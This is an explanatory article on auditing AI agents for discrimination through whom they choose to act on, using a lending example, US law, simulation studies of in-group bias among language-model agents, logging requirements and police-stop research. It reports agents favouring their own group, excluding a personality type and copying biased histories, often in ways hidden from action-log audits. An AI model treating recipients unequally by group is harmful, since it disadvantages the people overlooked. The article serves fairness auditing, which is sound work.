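# Auditing AI Agents for Discrimination in Whom They Choose to Act On

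## What does it mean to discriminate through the choice of recipient?

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions such as sending messages, making payments, opening investigations or assigning tasks without a person approving each step. The recipient is the person, organisation or other agent that an action is directed at. Some discrimination by agents would be obvious from their output, such as rude messages to one group or repeated refusals of its applications. An agent can also discriminate purely through its choice of recipients, even if every message is courteous and every payment proper. The unfairness is then in who got them and who got something else or nothing.

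Suppose a lender uses an agent to look after its existing borrowers. Each month the agent reviews their accounts and, where it finds a reason to act, either waives a late fee or sends a payment reminder. The lender keeps an action log, a time-stamped record of what the agent did and to whom. A manager checking on the agent would probably begin with the action mix, the share of each type of action in the log, regardless of who received it. The mix can't show whether the agent discriminates in choosing recipients. It could be half waivers and half reminders every month even if every waiver went to a man and every reminder to a woman. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, raised this problem for AI agents with a simulation in which bias affected who received each action but did not make hostile actions more common.

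### Where the unequal treatment enters

An agent can grant a borrower a waiver only if it has access to that borrower's account. The choice set is all the recipients the agent could have acted on at a given moment, including those it passed over. A database query, a contact list or the results of a search tool usually determine this set before the agent considers any account. If a query returns only borrowers with an email address on file, the agent never considers the others, so there is no decision about them to review.

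The agent selects people from the choice set to act on. A group's selection rate is the share of its members in the choice set whom the agent acted on, and a selection disparity is a difference in that rate between groups. The agent also assigns an action to each person it selects. An assignment disparity is a difference between groups in the actions their selected members receive.

The three stages multiply. For any group,

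share of the group that gets a waiver = share that enters the choice set × selection rate × share of those selected who get a waiver.

A gap at any stage carries through to the end unless a gap at another stage cancels it. The same arithmetic applies even though an agent may select and assign in a single decision, such as deciding to waive a particular borrower's fee without first deciding to contact that borrower.

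Much of the existing testing of agents examines how they treat people someone else has selected. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026), for example, gives a model the profile of a job applicant, a borrower or a patient, varies only a name that signals race and gender, and records the decision. Every profile gets a decision, so the model can't overlook anyone. This design can detect a lender's agent that treats two borrowers differently after opening both accounts, but not one that never opens the second account.

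### Two cases with the same action mix

Suppose the lender has 1,000 customers, 500 in group A and 500 in group B, all of them in the choice set. The agent contacts 200 of them, offering 100 a waiver and sending the other 100 a reminder. In case 1, it contacts 150 customers from A and 50 from B, and half of those contacted in each group get a waiver. In case 2, it contacts 100 customers from each group, but 80 of the waivers go to A and 20 to B.

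| | Case 1: group A | Case 1: group B | Case 2: group A | Case 2: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waivers | 75 | 25 | 80 | 20 |
| Reminders | 75 | 25 | 20 | 80 |
| No contact | 350 | 450 | 400 | 400 |
| All customers | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The action mix is 50/50 in both cases. Tabulating actions by group gives an auditor the first two rows of the table, which are enough to show the disparity in case 2. The agent gave waivers to 80 per cent of the A customers it contacted and 20 per cent of the B customers it contacted, an assignment disparity of 60 percentage points. The auditor can find this from the log alone, provided the log can be matched to group membership.

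For case 1, the same two rows give a waiver share of 50 per cent in each group, so there is no assignment disparity. The log contains three times as many A customers as B customers, but the auditor can't interpret that ratio without knowing how many people in each group the agent could have contacted. If the lender had 750 A customers and 250 B customers, the agent would have contacted 20 per cent of each group. If it had 900 and 100, the agent would have contacted about 17 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, and the disparity would run the other way. The actual figures are 500 and 500, which give selection rates of 30 per cent for group A and 10 per cent for group B. An ordinary action log doesn't provide these totals because it has no entry for people the agent passed over.

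The two cases do about the same harm to B customers hoping for a waiver. In case 1, 15 per cent of all A customers and 5 per cent of all B customers get one. In case 2, the figures are 16 and 4 per cent. But the harm shows up in only one of the cases in a table that any analyst could produce in a minute.

The remaining stage is even harder to see. Suppose the lender still has 500 customers in each group, but the query returns only those with an email address on file, which gives 450 A customers and 150 B customers. The agent contacts a third of each, again 150 and 50, and splits its waivers and reminders evenly. An auditor who looks only at the 600 customers on the list will compute identical selection rates for the two groups and pass the agent. But the outcome for customers is the same as in case 1, because 90 per cent of group A got onto the list and only 30 per cent of group B did.

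Economists have run into the same difficulty with human decision-makers. The survey *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes work by Bohren, Hull and Imas that separates direct discrimination, which occurs at the decision under study, from systemic discrimination, which is the rest of the total. The systemic part can come from earlier stages or from other areas of life. In the email example, if the two groups are alike in everything that ought to matter, the agent's own selection contributes nothing and the whole gap is systemic. Measuring the systemic part does not settle who is responsible for it. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) points out that US employment law generally does not hold employers liable for disparities that arose before people reached the labour market. A lender that wrote the query itself has a much weaker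 claim to such an excuse.

### Selection as benefit or burden

A high selection rate benefits a group when the agent is granting fee waivers and harms it when the agent is opening fraud checks. Tax audits are a well-documented example of harmful selection. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the US Internal Revenue Service audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though the agency does not observe race when it chooses whom to audit.

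Some actions are harder to classify as helpful or harmful. A payment reminder can save a forgetful borrower a late fee, but it can also be one more demand on a borrower who has no money. In case 1, group A gets more waivers and also more reminders, so whether the agent favoured group A depends partly on what a reminder is worth to its recipients. Counting waivers and reminders together as "contacts" hides this question. An auditor has to decide whether each type of action helps or hurts, and should do so before looking at the rates.

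People can object even to an apparent benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) concerned tax credits that a state agency awards to developers of low-income housing. The agency had approved credits for 49.7 per cent of the proposed non-elderly units in areas where fewer than a tenth of residents were white, compared with 37.4 per cent in areas that were at least nine-tenths white. The nonprofit that sued argued that the higher approval rate was harmful because it steered low-income housing into predominantly black inner-city areas and so kept the city segregated.

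### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating someone differently because of their group. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more without sufficient justification. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) gives the corresponding EU terms as direct and indirect discrimination. The National Research Council illustrates disparate impact with an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record, when doing so leads to proportionately fewer hires from disadvantaged racial groups and does little for any legitimate interest of the employer. In the lending example, an agent that skips borrowers whose surnames are typical of group B engages in disparate treatment. An agent that contacts only borrowers who opened the lender's app in the past week follows a neutral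 rule, but if B customers use the app less, the lender needs a good reason for the rule. The distinction is less clear when the agent relies on a proxy, a trait such as a postcode that tracks group membership closely enough to stand in for it.

Disparate treatment is hard to apply to software because the U.S. Supreme Court describes it as a matter of "discriminatory intent or motive". *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* gives a causal reading that suits agents better, in which group membership must have no direct effect on the decision. An auditor can investigate this without a theory of the agent's motives by changing only the group cue (the name, label, language or address that indicates a recipient's group) and checking whether the action changes. This does not settle whether a court would accept such evidence in place of intent.

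A disparate impact claim depends on whether the practice is justified, which the housing regulation in the Texas case tests in three steps. The plaintiff must prove that a particular practice causes the unequal effect. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice would serve the same interest with less discriminatory effect. The regulation doesn't cover taxes, but the audit findings illustrate an argument over alternatives. Among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a refundable credit for low earners, Elzayn and colleagues trace much of the racial gap to a policy decision to prioritize overclaimed refundable credits over other kinds of noncompliance. Selecting for total underreported tax instead, with the same number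 of audits of these claimants, would lower the Black share of those audited and detect more noncompliance, but each audit would cost more. Someone has to decide whether the saving from the current policy justifies the disparity, and that decision can't be made from statistics alone.

How far US law still covers disparate impact depends on the field, and in lending it is in dispute. The Supreme Court has recognised such claims in employment, age discrimination and housing. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which provides that the main statute against credit discrimination does not authorise them. The statute still forbids disparate treatment, and the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a summary of the regulation, lists "servicing and collection" among the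 parts of a credit transaction it covers, which would seem to include fee waivers and payment reminders. The April rule also bears directly on the choice of recipient, because it provides that a lender does not unlawfully discourage other consumers by aiming an encouraging statement at one group. Rouzer (2026), writing for an organisation that represents the plaintiffs, reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two groups challenged these changes in federal court on 29 October 2026. Whatever the outcome, an auditor of a lending agent has reason to measure both forms of discrimination, because a lender may want to know whether its agent overlooks a group for no good reason, even if no regulator will ask.

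### Statistical disparity and discrimination

A statistical disparity is a difference in rates between groups. It reflects discrimination if it arose because the agent treated people differently based on their group, or followed a rule that disadvantages the group without adequate justification. The National Research Council says that differences in outcome do not by themselves establish even the presence of discrimination, though investigators can use them to decide where to look. For example, women in the United States live longer than men, but hardly anyone attributes this to discrimination against men. In the Texas case, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly held that a disparate-impact claim based on a statistical disparity must fail if the plaintiff cannot point to a policy of the defendant's that causes the disparity.

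Chance is one innocent explanation, but it is easy to rule out here. If the agent had drawn its 200 contacts at random from the 1,000 customers, the number from group A would have fallen between about 88 and 112 in roughly 95 draws out of 100, whereas in Case 1 it was 150. Ruling out chance shows only that the agent's choices were somehow related to group membership.

The more serious explanation is a relevant difference between the groups. Suppose the lender told the agent to contact only borrowers who are behind on their payments, and that 300 A customers and 100 B customers are behind. In case 1 the agent then contacted half of the eligible customers in each group, and the gap between 30 and 10 per cent disappears once the auditor compares only eligible customers. Sometimes group membership is itself relevant to the task. Lee gives the example of agents that represent teams with different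 specialisations, where sending one team more work of a certain kind may be sensible. Whether such a reason is good enough depends on the purpose of the action, so the auditor needs to know what the operator was trying to achieve as well as what the agent did.

Equal selection rates don't prove fairness either. In case 2, the agent contacted 100 customers from each group, a selection rate of 20 per cent for both. If 100 A customers and 300 B customers were behind on their payments, and the agent contacted only people who were behind, it reached all of those in group A but only a third of those in group B.

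## Do AI agents treat recipients differently by group?

Researchers have found group bias in several simulations of AI agents. The bias varies greatly in size between models, and some recent models showed none until they had seen others favour their own group. Some experiments let the agent choose whom to act on, which can reveal a selection disparity. Lee's simulation, which raised the problem of the action mix, fixes the recipient and tests only which action the agent takes.

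### A simulation with two invented groups

Lee placed 20 agents in a simulated social environment for 500 turns. On each turn the software picked one agent to act and a random other agent as the recipient, so each agent acted about 25 times. The acting agent chose one of six actions: compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, respond neutrally, gossip about a third agent, or criticise. Half the agents belonged to a group called Kappa and half to one called Tilon. The names were invented and unrelated to an agent's ability or past conduct.

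Each agent has a trust score for every other agent, between 0 and 1 and starting at 0.5. The language model doesn't set these scores. A fixed rule changes them after each action:

| Action | Change in actor's trust in target | Change in target's trust in actor |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Compliment | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Alliance offer | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 |
| Gossip | −0.05 | 0 |
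| Criticise | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Gossip about an agent also lowers the listener's trust in that agent by 0.05. Each agent's prompt includes its current scores, so earlier actions can influence later ones.

Lee used two measures. In-group bias describes where trust ends up:

in-group bias of an agent = its average trust in its own group − its average trust in the other group.

Action homophily describes the behaviour that leads there. If Δt is the change in the actor's trust caused by a single action, then

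H = E[Δt | target in same group] − E[Δt | target in other group],

where E means the average. For example, Llama complimented its own group 11.9 percentage points more often than the other group when it could see the labels. A compliment is worth 0.15, so this gap alone gives a homophily of about 0.018, close to the 0.019 that Lee reports.

The experiment covered six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Lee ran each model 20 times in each condition. In the first condition the prompt never revealed the target's group. In the second it gave the group of the actor, the target and every agent on the list of trust scores. The third kept the labels visible and made cooperation scarce, by allowing each agent only two acts of cooperation or alliance offers in every ten of its turns. A later variant showed labels only in the header of the prompt, which names the actor's group and the target's.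 The mean in-group bias was:

| Model | Labels hidden | Labels visible | Labels in header only | Labels visible, cooperation scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.022 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
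| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

Bias was close to zero when the group labels were hidden and rose significantly in all six models when they were visible. In five of the models, agents more often directed their usual friendly action at their own group and a neutral response at the other group. In one Qwen3 run, an agent described as "diplomatic and fair" met a Tilon agent and then a Kappa agent, with a trust score of 0.50 for both. It sent the Tilon agent a neutral greeting and complimented the Kappa agent, who belonged to its own group.

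The full prompt can show group labels 21 times, so the header-only variant tests whether the bias depends on repetition. Two mentions still produced a significant bias in every model. After subtracting the baseline with hidden labels, 34 per cent of the bias remained in Llama and 80 per cent in Mistral. An operator who removes most group labels from a prompt but leaves one beside the recipient's name may therefore remove only part of the bias.

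Lee also tried a system prompt that described competition between the groups and the advantages of sticking together. If the agents were only doing what they thought was expected of them, this should have increased the bias. It did so slightly for Falcon and OLMo, but the bias fell in the other four models. Under this prompt, Llama, Mistral and Gemma gave compliments in 98 to 99 per cent of turns, which left little room to treat the groups differently. Mistral's in-group bias was −0.001, effectively none, although Lee counts the rise from −0.007 with hidden labels as statistically significant. Qwen3 began to direct gossip at the other group, which it had almost never done under the neutral prompt.

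Scarcity did not increase bias in any model, contrary to a well-known theory in social psychology that competition for resources makes groups more hostile. Under scarcity, Llama gave compliments in about 93 per cent of turns, up from 85 per cent, and the gap between the groups shrank from 11.9 points to 5.3. The limit itself can hardly explain the smaller gap, because Llama almost never cooperated or offered alliances.

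### From small gaps to differences in trust

To estimate how unequal treatment builds up, Lee ran a separate simulation without language models. Its agents could only compliment or respond neutrally, and Lee varied how much more often they complimented their own group. After 500 turns, in-group bias was about 0.012 per percentage point of difference, so a 10-point gap produced a bias of 0.119.

This rate overpredicts the bias in the main experiment. In the scarcity condition, Llama's gap was 5.3 points, which gives a predicted bias of 0.064, but the observed bias was only 0.009. In the condition with visible labels and no scarcity, the gap was 11.9 points, which gives a predicted bias of about 0.14, but the observed bias was 0.033. Lee compares the 0.064 predicted for the first condition with the 0.033 observed in the second and calls them close.

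The published trust rules imply a lower rate. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so 500 turns give each pair about 2.6 encounters. Each compliment adds 0.15 to trust in both directions. A one-percentage-point gap should therefore add about 2.6 × 0.15 × 0.01 = 0.004 to in-group bias, a third of Lee's figure. For Llama, this predicts 0.047 with visible labels and 0.021 under scarcity. Both predictions are still higher than the observed values, perhaps because trust can't rise above 1.

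The bias was still growing when the runs ended, which supports Lee's warning that small differences can accumulate. How fast they would accumulate in a real system depends on whether its agents keep something like a trust score and how that score affects their later choices. An auditor can measure the difference in treatment directly, without converting it into a trust score.

### Could an auditor find this bias in the log?

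Lee describes the discrimination as "invisible to standard action-log audits", which is broadly right for an audit that only counts actions. The action mix changed significantly in all six models when labels became visible, but no action's share moved by more than 0.6 percentage points for Llama or 1.3 for Gemma. The largest shifts in the other four models were 3.4 to 9.8 points, and these were between harmless actions, such as Qwen3's shift from compliments to cooperation. An auditor would need a comparison log from the same agents with the labels hidden to notice even these shifts.

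But the log also names the target of each action, so a table of actions by group reveals the bias, as it did in case 2 of the lending example. Lee's published tables of this kind cover only the scarcity condition. For Llama they give:

| Llama under scarcity | Own group | Other group | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | 96.2% | 90.9% | 93.4% |
| Neutral | 3.7% | 9.0% | 6.5% |

The first two columns show that members of the other group were more than twice as likely to get a merely neutral response. The last column alone would suggest a uniformly polite agent. If the turns are treated as independent, the gap in compliments is more than ten standard errors over the 10,000 turns in the table. In a single run of 500 turns it would be between two and three, so an auditor with a short log could miss it. The same table for OLMo shows almost no difference between groups. OLMo cooperated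 with 22.9 per cent of its own group and 22.4 per cent of the other, and its in-group bias under scarcity was zero.

Lee found an assignment disparity, so we can't infer from it whom the agents would have approached if free to choose, or how they would treat labels that mean something. Lee expects real social categories to produce stronger effects, because models have learned associations with them from human writing. The effects could also be weaker, because developers train models not to discriminate on familiar grounds such as race and sex. Some labels that occur naturally in agent systems do seem to matter. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) studied prompts that tell agents which model family their peers belong to. Its tests with mislabelled agents suggest that the visible label caused the effect on cooperation.

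### When agents choose for themselves

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, let language models choose whom to connect to in a growing social network. In their main simulations, each newcomer saw a random list of 50 existing members and picked three. The prompt gave one attribute of the newcomer, such as gender or political orientation. It also gave the same attribute and the number of existing connections for each member on the list. Because the researchers controlled the list, they knew every option each newcomer had.

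One study tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, and all four preferred to connect a newcomer with similar people. The study scored this preference from 0 (connections ignore the attribute) to 1 (every connection is within a group). GPT-4o mini scored close to 1 on almost every attribute, while Gemini scored high on politics but low on gender. Averaged over the models, political orientation divided the networks most sharply, and gender and education divided them least.

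A single similarity score can miss another kind of disparity, in which everyone chooses one group more often. In the gender networks, about 45 per cent of links went from women to women and about 25 per cent from men to men. Most of the rest went from men to women, so women received well over half of all links. People without a college degree also chose graduates more often than graduates chose them. The favoured groups ended up with more connections on average, which could bring them still more, because the models also preferred well-connected people.

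These results are strong, but the task was artificial. The prompt gave only two facts about each person, and one of them was the attribute under test. A model with no other basis for choosing may rely on a trait that it would ignore if it knew more. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy et al., 2026) gave agents much more freedom. Fifty agents with detailed personas and lasting memories could post publicly, send private messages, join group chats, or contact no one. The researchers ran the same world ten times using Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters, a much larger model than any of Lee's.

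Almost all the agents talked to one another at first, and then most narrowed their contacts to a few lasting partners. They did not prefer partners from their own region, and similarity of personality had only a weak effect. How the agents expressed themselves in their first two hours of contact predicted lasting partnerships better. Pairs whose emotional tone was similar and unusually marked were 1.24 times as likely as average to form a lasting bond. Alisch and colleagues contrast the lack of regional preference with the strong homophily that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found. The two results don't directly conflict, because region is a different kind of group from politics or religion, and the regional measure was one of the few that varied noticeably between runs. Together, they suggest that choosing from a short list of labelled strangers exaggerates how much agents sort themselves by group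 in ordinary use.

Agents can also exclude one type of recipient without favouring their own type. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick one of six agents as a partner for a task. They told it that the candidates were identical in capability, speed and cost and differed only in personality. One was open to new ideas, one conscientious, one extraverted, one agreeable, one anxious and vigilant, and one balanced. The researchers randomised the candidates' names and order in each trial.

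When assigned no personality, Claude chose the conscientious candidate in 103 of 150 trials, the open one in 33 and the vigilant one in 14. It never chose the other three. The choice depended heavily on the task. Claude chose the open candidate in every trial that called for creative ideas and the conscientious one in nearly every planning trial. In another 225 trials, the researchers gave the choosing agent one of the five marked personalities. It picked a partner with the same personality 11.1 per cent of the time, less than the 16.7 per cent expected from random choice.

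Some personalities were popular with all the agents, so the neutral agent's preferences are a better comparison than random choice. If the other agents had shared those preferences, about 45 of the 225 choices would have matched the chooser's own personality, but only 25 did. Most of the shortfall came from conscientious agents, who often picked someone vigilant or open, apparently to make up for what they lacked.

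The agreeable candidate was never selected in the 375 trials, although an even spread would have given it about 62 selections. Personality isn't a protected category, and the wording may explain the result, since the candidate was described as "reluctant to voice disagreement". But the result shows that an agent can completely exclude one type of recipient because of a sentence or two, even when the prompt says that all the candidates are equally capable. If such a description were more common for members of one social group, it could act as a proxy for that group.

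### Are humans treated as outsiders?

Agents increasingly deal with both people and other agents, and an operator might worry that they will favour other agents. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each agent divided points between two targets, receiving none itself, by choosing one of 13 columns in a payoff table. Column 7 treats the targets equally, and lower-numbered columns favour the first target at the other's expense. In one version of the table, column 1 gives the first target 19 points and takes 14 from the other.

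When both targets belonged to the same group, the average choice was close to column 7. When one target was from the agent's own group and the other from a rival group of agents, the average fell to between 2.84 and 4.67, depending on the payoffs. The average was lowest with the payoffs where the rival lost the fewest points for each point the other target gained. With those payoffs, more unequal choices also produce a larger combined total, so the size of the shift doesn't measure hostility alone.

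When the researchers then told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the bias disappeared. Average choices between the two groups were 6.72 to 6.95, statistically indistinguishable from choices within a group. This protection depends on what the agent believes, and the bias returned when the researchers tampered with the agents' stored beliefs about whether their counterparts were human. The prompts also cast the agents as school pupils, which makes it hard to tell how far the original bias depended on recognising the others as AI. Auditors may likewise find that an agent behaves well toward recipients described as human and worse toward those it identifies only by an account number.

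### Bias in a group decision

Many agent systems divide a decision among several models, which makes a biased component harder to find. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of three different models that debated predictions about people. The models predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year in one dataset, and whether a bank customer is a high credit risk in the other. They saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own for up to five rounds. The researchers measured bias as a difference between men and women, for instance in how accurate the predictions were.

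In one system, the three models had accuracy gaps of 0.108, 0.109 and 0.115 when they worked alone on the income data. When they debated, the gap rose to 0.133 or 0.136, depending on the debate format. In another system of three models, the gap fell from between 0.095 and 0.109 alone to 0.077 in one format. Across all the systems, debate reduced the gap slightly at the median, by 3 per cent on the income data and 8 per cent on the credit data. But in the worst 5 per cent of comparisons, the gap grew by at least 38 per cent on the income data and 45 per cent on the credit data.

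The individual examples deserve some caution. The income test used only 488 people, so the standard error of an accuracy gap is nearly 0.04. Comparing systems on the same people removes some of that noise, but a change from 0.115 to 0.133 could still be chance. Like *AgentFairBench*, the experiment can't show who gets overlooked. It still gives auditors a reason to test the whole system that will be deployed, because models that pass separately may fail when combined.

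### What is known about frontier models

Lee's models are small, and most of the others in these experiments are old. The best evidence on recent frontier models comes from *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), which tested 15 OpenAI models and three from Anthropic. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups first played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between one member of each group. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions that differed in one respect, such as whether it could see its history or the group labels. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus those it gave to the member of the other group.

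In the usual version of this game, the agent must give away all ten points. A bare label had a large effect on many models in that version, as it did in the experiment with school pupils. Chen then let the agent keep points for itself. Among the twelve OpenAI models with a substantial label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2, and GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 9.6 to 2.3. The effect in Lee's simulation might also shrink if the agent had to give something up, since it gives up nothing by complimenting someone.

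When giving had a cost, favouritism depended more on what the agents had seen than on the label. Seeing a history of earlier rounds increased favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and these models extended the favouritism to strangers with the same labels. Chen also found that hiding the labels did not eliminate favouritism, because agents remembered which group each named individual belonged to. When Chen also gave the candidates new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 models. An operator who deletes a group field but leaves familiar names in an agent's memory could have the same problem.

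GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 behaved differently. They divided the points evenly from the start, with or without a cost, and so never built up a biased history. In the ten opening rounds and the tests that followed them, Astra split the points five and five in 590 of 592 replies. Chen then replaced the real history with a scripted one in which each group favoured itself:

| Favouritism, in points out of 10 | After a biased history | After an even-handed history | After a history of favouring the other group |
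|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Astra and Sonnet copied whatever behaviour they had seen. Opus largely resisted favouring its own group but copied generosity toward the other. Chen concludes that the models favour their group because they conform to the behaviour they observe, not because they have a fixed loyalty to it. If so, a model that passes a test among copies of itself that act fairly might still discriminate after joining a system whose records are full of biased decisions. An auditor should therefore test the model with the records it will see in use.

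Information about how individuals have behaved can also override group membership. In another script, the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy and the outsider had always been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Prompt wording also mattered, especially for smaller models. One plain rewording eliminated the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini.

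Chen's experiment asks frontier models to divide a few points between two candidates with arbitrary labels. It doesn't establish how the models treat groups defined by race, sex or religion, or how they choose whom to contact from a list of hundreds of customers. Lee's experiment doesn't establish this either, because it used small models and gave them recipients at random. The studies that let models choose their partners freely also leave these questions unanswered, because they used older or smaller models or tested traits such as region and personality.

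## What must a log record before selection can be tested?

As case 1 of the lending example showed, an auditor can't calculate selection rates from a list of actions, because the list leaves out the people the agent passed over. A lender whose agent reviews every account each month can work out later who they were, provided it keeps old versions of its customer database. This fails when the agent searches for its own recipients. A recruiting agent that looks for engineers online might see 40 profiles out of thousands that fit the job, and the same search a month later would return different people. The operator therefore has to log the choice set when the agent makes its choice.

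### What to record about each choice

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Actor | Tell apart agents, or model versions, that behave differently |
| Recipient | Match the action to a group |
| Action | Separate benefits from burdens |
| Time | Establish what had already happened and who was available |
| Options shown, in order | Calculate selection rates and check for an effect of position |
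| Search or retrieval step | Find out who dropped out before the agent saw the list |
| Operator's instructions | Trace a disparity to a rule the operator set |
| Agent's memory at that moment | Check whether earlier records influenced the choice |
| Attempts that were blocked | See what the agent tried to do as well as what it did |

The first four fields make up an ordinary action log. Most of the others describe what was available to the agent when it chose.

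The log must record the order of the options because an agent may simply take the first few names on a list. If the search tool ranks members of group A higher, such an agent will contact more of them even if it ignores group membership. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) describes a similar problem on recruitment platforms, where click and application rates mix together exposure, preference, qualification and interface effects. A candidate may have received no clicks because they were unsuitable or because they were listed on the fifth page.

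The log needs a separate entry for the search step because the agent often writes the query. If the agent searches for "recent graduates of top universities", it has already excluded everyone else, and the results understate the choice set. The log should record the query, any filters, the number of matches and the results the tool returned.

The instructions can also determine much of the outcome before selection begins. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who used generative AI. AI was defining job qualifications and writing interview rubrics, often before anyone realised a decision was under way, although the recruiters believed they had the final say. In a system of several agents, one model may write the criteria that another applies. A log that starts with the list of candidates would not show how those criteria were set.

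Memory is easy to lose because agents overwrite it. In Lee's simulation, each agent carried a summary of its past interactions, which the software updated every 20 turns. Auditors can't tell from the final version what the agent had read at turn 107. They have a strong reason to save each version, because Chen found that a biased history can lead otherwise even-handed models to discriminate.

Lee's scarcity condition illustrates the value of logging blocked attempts. When an agent had used up its allowance of cooperation and alliance offers, the software replaced any further attempt with a neutral response. It logged both the intended action and the override. Without that entry, an agent that tried to help someone would leave the same record as one that chose to do nothing. From the blocked attempts, Lee defines

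attempt bias = share aimed at the agent's own group − own group's share of all targets.

The second term is about 0.474, because the software picked targets at random and 9 of the other 19 agents belonged to the actor's group. If 60 out of 100 blocked attempts were aimed at the agent's own group, the attempt bias would be about 0.13. A lender could calculate attempt bias in the same way for waivers that a monthly spending cap prevented. But a lending agent chooses its own recipients, so the auditor would need the choice set to know what share to expect.

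### Police records begin with the stop

Police research offers the most developed account of what goes wrong when records begin only after selection. Officers see many people and stop a few, and the files cover only the stops. Researchers have used these files to study whether officers use force more readily against minority civilians. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that comparing stops of minority and white civilians misleads if race affects who gets stopped, even when the researcher controls for every relevant difference between the stops.

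Suppose officers stop people from group A only for serious conduct, but stop people from group B for trivial conduct as well:

| | Stops | Uses of force | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, serious | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Group B, serious | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| Group B, trivial | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Group B, all stops | 200 | 16 | 8% |

In serious cases, officers used force more often against group B than against group A. But they also stopped 100 people from B for conduct they would have ignored in A, and those stops rarely led to force. The extra stops lowered B's overall rate to 8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for A, so discrimination in whom officers stopped hid discrimination in their use of force.

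Knox and colleagues derive a correction. Let ρ be the share of B's stops that would not have happened to someone from A in the same situation. Then

effect of group on force, per stop of a B member = (B's rate − A's rate) + ρ × A's rate.

In the example ρ is 0.5, so the effect is (8 − 10) + 0.5 × 10 = 3 percentage points, or 6 extra uses of force in 200 stops. Four occurred in serious stops and two in stops that should not have happened.

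Stop records contain almost no information about ρ, so Knox and colleagues took 0.32 for Black civilians from an earlier study of New York stops. A second study using a different method implied at least 0.34. They applied the correction to about five million stops by the New York Police Department between 2003 and 2013. Under the usual analysis, about 10 per cent of the force used against Black and Hispanic civilians was discriminatory, and the corrected figure was 39 per cent. The *Corrigendum* (2026) reports a coding error that slightly altered some of the article's other estimates but none of its conclusions.

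The correction assumes that officers meet both groups in comparable circumstances and never stop a white civilian where they would have let a minority civilian pass. Both assumptions are contestable, but the usual analysis needs a stronger one. Researchers can read the raw gap as the effect of race among the people stopped only if they assume that officers don't discriminate at all in whom they stop.

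Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that a researcher can ask a narrower question. Suppose a prosecutor decides whether to charge people the police have already arrested. Even if the arrests were discriminatory, a researcher can ask whether the prosecutor would have decided differently had the file described a person of another race. The arrest happens after the officer perceives the person's race but before the prosecutor does. Researchers can answer this question with records of arrested people if a condition called subset ignorability holds. It requires that, among arrested people whose files look the same to the researcher, race is unrelated to what the prosecutor would have decided under either racial description.

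Knox, Lowe and Mummolo objected in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020) that this condition would rarely hold for police stops. If officers stop minority civilians for jaywalking but white civilians only for assault, the condition holds only if force is equally likely in both kinds of encounter. Researchers could compare stops for assault with each other if the files were complete, but an officer's suspicion or mood affects both the decision to stop someone and the use of force, and is seldom recorded.

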